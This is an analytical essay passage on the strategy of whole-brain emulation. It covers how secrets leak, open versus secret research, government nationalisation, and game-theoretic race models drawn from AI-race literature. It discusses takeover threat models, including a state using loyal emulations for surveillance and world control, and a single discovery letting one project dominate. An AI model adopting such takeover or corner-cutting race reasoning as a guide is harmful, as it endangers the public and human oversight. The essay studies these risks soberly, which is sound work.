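The essay allows for a similar case, in which Flourish, Astera Neuro or another group has already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms. An emulation project could then add little to the danger, and it might make sense to race for a human emulation by filling in the connectome and whatever else was missing. A sealed project would also be more feasible because it could be quick. The author also accepts that he may be wrong about how easily AI companies can use partial emulations, and that an emulation without learning might be both easy and useful.

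### What a brain map gives away

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for his work on AI safety, gives the most detailed reply. He agrees that an organisation trying to build true human emulations would probably do harm, but he disagrees about connectomics and would like much more of it.

He starts by dividing the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex mostly runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that an AI company that understood this algorithm could build something very powerful. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the basis of innate drives, such as the reactions behind loneliness and compassion. Understanding these could help researchers give an AI decent motives.

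He argues that a connectome would reveal little about the cortex that AI companies could not already learn. Scientists have published thousands of studies of the cortex's small circuits, and the MICrONS map is already public. A map of the entire brain would repeat the same patterns on a larger scale. Because it is a snapshot, it might show what an animal had learned, but a company would want to know how the animal learns.

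The innate drives are different because they depend on a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own wiring and purpose. Byrnes estimates that graduate students carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, describing three thousand groups would take 300 years. Researchers could use a connectome to decide which groups to study first, though it would not explain the groups by itself. He thinks a basic human connectome might be ready around 2040, or after 2050 if money is short.

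The essay largely defers to Byrnes on the neuroscience but does not accept his argument. It points out that many people have justified AI research by saying that a small increase in danger would bring a large gain in safety, and that the results have been bad. It compares the situation to a used-car lot that probably contains one good bargain, where a buyer who can't tell which car it is should go elsewhere. Byrnes answers that such suspicion is healthy, but somebody still has to examine each argument on its merits.

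If Byrnes is right about the cortex, a public scan would greatly help other emulation projects but hardly help AI companies. A leaked cell model would help both, because it would reveal the rules by which synapses change. A sponsor worried about AI might therefore publish its maps and keep its work on learning secret. A profit-seeking company would do the opposite if its only expensive asset were the scan.

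Byrnes also doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it. He says even the fastest modern computer could not run Pong, a video game from 1972, in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine. Programmers run old games easily because they know the games' logic and can ignore the transistors. But Sandberg and Bostrom thought knowing the local rules of the brain's parts would be enough to emulate it.

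How easily the secret would leak depends largely on who is right in this disagreement. If Byrnes is right, the winning project will have discovered a compact algorithm that one employee could explain to another in a single conversation. Governments would also find it hard to contain. Byrnes mentions that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the courts struck the controls down. If the emulation instead depends on millions of adjustments that nobody fully understands, as in the fictional case of Emma, an employee could not give it away in a short explanation, and a rival would need the emulation file itself.

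### What openness buys

Publication is the fastest channel, and most of the field's progress so far has been published. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how quickly ideas spread through the American economy. The most common gap between a paper and a citation to it is about three years when a university is involved, and 3.3 years when one firm's scientists cite another's. For the same firms' technology, the gap is 4.8 years. These figures overstate how long it takes to learn of an idea, because whoever cites it must first do and publish their own work. The difference between the figures is more reliable, and suggests that open science spreads about a year and a half sooner than industrial technology.

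That difference adds up over a long project. In the model with 100 discoveries, the leader finishes after 9.5 years if outsiders publish eight discoveries a year, but would need 40 years on its own. If the leader and its rival had no outside help but shared everything immediately, both would finish after about 22 years. Secrecy lengthens the leader's lead but makes both teams much slower.

A leader can get most of these benefits without giving anything back, as long as others keep publishing. Each company has a reason to do this, but all of them would suffer if every company did. Celera did it with the public project's sequence. An emulation company could do the same with public brain maps, but probably not with cell models if the best modellers had all moved to companies like Flourish.

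Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work. Critics could challenge Eon's claim about its fly in detail because the company had described its method and used a published brain model. Only a secret project's own staff could check whether its emulation was as sane, and as faithful to the original person, as it seemed, and their salaries and shares would depend on the answer.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open science and free software for emulation, provided the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, in which case openness makes the technology safer. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may make the technology more dangerous, because anyone who could steal enough processor time could run as many emulations as they liked.

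## When governments would step in and what racing does to caution

A company that protected its emulation from thieves could still lose it to its own government. Shulman thought any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would probably nationalise a private firm that was about to release emulations. He expected governments to use national security laws to do it.

### Why a state might take over

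Shulman thought cheap emulations would soon outnumber biological humans and would work for less than a human needs to live on. He expected them to upset the military balance and to force democracies to either deny them the vote or hand them power. He thought governments were less likely to knowingly let a private company bring this about than to let private citizens build nuclear missiles.

In one of Shulman's scenarios, a state with sole control of the technology scans a few people chosen for skill and loyalty, tests their copies exhaustively and gives them the country's server farms. Some of the copies operate military robots and watch the population, while others design better emulations. The government no longer has to fear a revolt, and it eventually controls the rest of the world. Shulman said he would prefer treaties backed by inspection. The only alternative he saw in an unstable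 arms race was to trust the motives of whoever was ahead.

Shulman expected governments to seize the technology when they learned that somebody had a cheap method, but Miller thought they would act earlier, on proof of a first, extremely expensive emulation. Because computers kept getting cheaper, he reasoned, everyone would conclude that cheap emulations were coming, and governments would spend trillions on their own projects. If running costs take five to six and a half years to fall to a professional's wage, as estimated earlier, state projects could start that much sooner than Shulman's account implies.

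Miller also feared a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. The American and Chinese armed forces might both want to slow down and make sure that emulations would be friendly to people, but each would gain by taking huge risks to win. He hoped America would be so far ahead that China would not try to compete and America could go slowly, but China's growth made him doubt it.

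### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought Shulman and Miller had assumed a war without giving a reason for one. He argued that nuclear weapons are only good for fighting, whereas firms and countries would adopt emulation as they would any technology that lowers costs. He thought a leading country might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but that self-interest would discourage it from destroying everyone else's property.

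A week later he generalized the argument. Every new technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a race. Anyone can also describe a conflict as a total war, in which the other side will accept only victory and cooperation is pointless. Believing this can make it true, because "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists".

Hanson conceded that emulation was the largest disruption he could foresee, and that large disruptions alarm whoever is ahead and encourage whoever is behind. If computing was the last technology to be ready, emulated workers would displace people gradually. But if the last breakthrough in cell modelling came when computers were already cheap, one group could suddenly become enormously rich, and might turn that wealth into military power if it believed it was in a total war. Anyone with good evidence that powerful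 rivals thought this way might have to fight too, and Hanson said he would fight in a total war.

He still wanted to know why emulation should lead to war when people settle most conflicts within a system of peace and property. He warned that careless talk about such a war could help cause it. He also thought governments had wasted money on many projects to win technological races, because they overestimate the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead.

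Yudkowsky answered that beliefs about war decide the outcome in only the second of three cases. If progress is smooth, nobody can take over even if every project keeps its results to itself. If progress is steeper, one project will pull ahead unless they share. If a single discovery can open a huge gap, the project that makes it could take over even after years of sharing. He put advanced nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third. A lead of one to three years, shortened by leaks, suggests that emulation belongs in one of the first two, unless emulated researchers widen the lead dramatically.

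### Whether it would be a prisoner's dilemma

A small example shows what each side has to assume. Suppose two states are racing, and being first is worth 10 and being second is worth nothing. If both are careful, neither causes a disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 5. A state that rushes always beats a careful rival, but with probability *d* it causes a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so it expects 10 × (1 − *d*).

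If *d* is below 50%, each state does better by rushing whatever its rival does, as Miller feared. Above 50%, each prefers to be careful if it trusts the other to be careful, and to rush if it doesn't, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other, which is Hanson's point.

The 50% threshold depends on what the loser gets. If being second is worth 8, because the loser can soon buy or copy the winner's emulations, a state gains by rushing against a careful rival only when *d* is below 10%. Miller therefore has to assume that the second state loses nearly everything or that rushing is fairly safe, while Hanson has to assume that the winner's gains spread and that governments know this.

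The same dispute has come up over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the claim that the race to build AGI is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, because it increases several risks, makes opponents more likely to race, and may have smaller benefits than it appears to.

AI also partly tests Shulman's prediction about nationalisation. The American government has left the leading AI companies in private hands, although they are trying to build machines that could do most human work. In September 2026 it chose a voluntary agreement with some of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Shulman could reply that his claim was about presidents who understand the stakes, but that would make the claim hard to test.

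### A model of racing and caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much caution teams would give up to win a race for AI. Their model has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
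- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and *µ* and *e* both equal 1. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5, since half of all wins end in disaster, so the team gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it raises the chance of disaster by 0.01, so it loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and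 the chance of disaster is 50%.

The general results depend on what the teams know:

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ* / (*en*) | 1 − *µ* / (*en*) |
| Their own capability, *x* | *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *µn* / [(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ* / *e* | 1 − *µ* / [*e*(*n* + 1)] |

In the last row, *Δ* is the gap in capability between the best team and the second-best. Safety cannot exceed 1, so when *µ* is large some teams take full precautions and the formulas for the risk of disaster become longer. The next table uses the longer formulas where necessary.

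| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and a larger role for skill both make the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

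Surprisingly, knowing teams' capabilities increases the danger. A team that learns it is weak tries to make up for it by taking risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind does the same. If everyone's capability is known and enmity is 1, a leader with a gap of 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, while a leader with a gap of 1 could be completely safe. A long lead would therefore give a team time to be careful, a benefit that Hanson and Shulman hardly discussed.

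*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for part of this. Participants played a race in which unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward and faster progress, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Falling behind drove players to make unsafe moves, though people playing a game have much less to lose than a government does.

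The result on knowledge looks less secure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. Both findings can hold, because teams in the older model choose only once and make no agreements. Knowing that a rival is close may tempt a team to cut corners, but two teams that want to slow down together have to be able to check on each other. Shulman's preference for inspected treaties depends on such checks. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust.

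### How well the model fits emulation

According to EA Forum's *AI race*, the model applies to any technology where the first team to succeed gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing precautions. The first condition is doubtful for emulation, since imitators could take much of the market and cheap AI has made emulation less valuable. The condition holds better for a sponsor who wants fame, because most of the fame goes to the first team.

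The second condition holds for only some precautions. A team has to make its emulation sane to win the race, but it can win without running long tests, getting proper consent from the person it scans, protecting the file or treating the failed versions decently.

Failed versions of an emulation may be people. When Hanson described engineers trying many shortcuts and checking whether the emulation stayed sane, Yudkowsky called the process completely unethical and said it involved torture and murder. Hanson answered that he saw nothing obviously unethical in experimenting on a willing emulated volunteer, or on yourself. But a volunteer agrees before anyone knows what the shortcut will do to her, and the damaged copy may no longer be able to withdraw. A team in a race also has less time to find out whether the copy wants to withdraw.

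The model's worst mismatch with emulation is its assumption that the winning team loses everything in a disaster, which gives that team a strong reason to be careful. If an emulation suffers, or is a flawed copy of the person who paid for it, most of the harm falls on somebody other than the builder. Suppose the winner in the two-team example loses only 80% of its prize when something goes wrong, and the loser gets nothing either way. Both teams then choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the winner loses two thirds of its prize or less, they take no precautions at all. Laws that made builders pay for harm to emulations would matter more here than in a race where failure ruins everyone.

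A flawed emulation is easier to correct than the disaster in the model, which happens once and ends the game, because a team can stop the program and go back to an earlier version. But the team has to notice the flaw first, and a mind that deteriorates over months might pass every test that a hurried team has time to run. By the time anyone notices, customers could be running thousands of copies with the same defect.

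For most of the race, the teams in such a small field would also know roughly how far along their rivals were. That could change near the end if a company finished the last stage in secret.

### Races with only one runner

A state can give up caution even when nobody is competing with it. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, kept the idea secret for years. Yet in August 1939 he and Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start work on a bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that Hitler decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. His advisers thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. Germany's leading nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg, also could not guarantee that a bomb wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere.

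The American project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when he learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he had left. The essay suggests the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade.

The missile gap was a similar mistake. In the late 1950s the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. The essay quotes Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who recalled that the real number was four, against about forty American ones. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) gives a higher figure of 10–25 launchers, which is still fewer than the United States had. According to another document published by the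 State Department, the official estimate for mid-1961 had been 50–100 launchers, and opinions within the intelligence agencies had ranged from "a few" to 125.

Readers of the essay raised fair objections. The choice to race Hitler was reasonable given what people knew in 1939, and the essay's author agrees. He also picked cases that suit his argument. States have underestimated their rivals too, as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build a bomb and it took four. The essay's cases show that mistaken races happen, but not how often. They also suggest that a race is hard to stop, since neither project slowed down when the mistake became known.

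Whether states would make this mistake over emulation depends on which technology they are waiting for. Spies could count the microscopes a rival had for scanning a human brain, but governments would have to judge its cell models from rumours and boasts. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed to be turning out missiles "like sausages" when he had almost none. A start-up could frighten a foreign government in the same way by announcing a human emulation on evidence as weak as Eon's for its fly.

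### What governments are doing in 2026

So far there is little sign of such fears. Governments fund national programmes to map the brain, such as America's BRAIN CONNECTS, but these are meant to help neuroscience. No government appears to have a national programme to build an emulation, or export controls or security reviews aimed at emulation or brain maps. A secret programme would not show up in public, but the open projects don't look like part of a race. Even the data from MICrONS, which America's intelligence agencies paid for, are online for anyone in any country to use.

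Governments treat AI as strategic, and this could affect emulation indirectly. American limits on selling advanced processors to China would make it harder to run an emulation there, although emulation was not the reason for them. Controls on brain scans would achieve less, because so much of that work is already public.

AI also weakens the case for seizing an emulation company. A state that wanted tireless engineers and operators for its military robots could use AI first, without having to worry whether an emulation would stay loyal to the person it used to be. Governments might still want to stop an emulation project to prevent suffering or to keep the technology from a rival. The first emulation would be the easiest to stop, because the processors it needs would probably be in a few large data centres.
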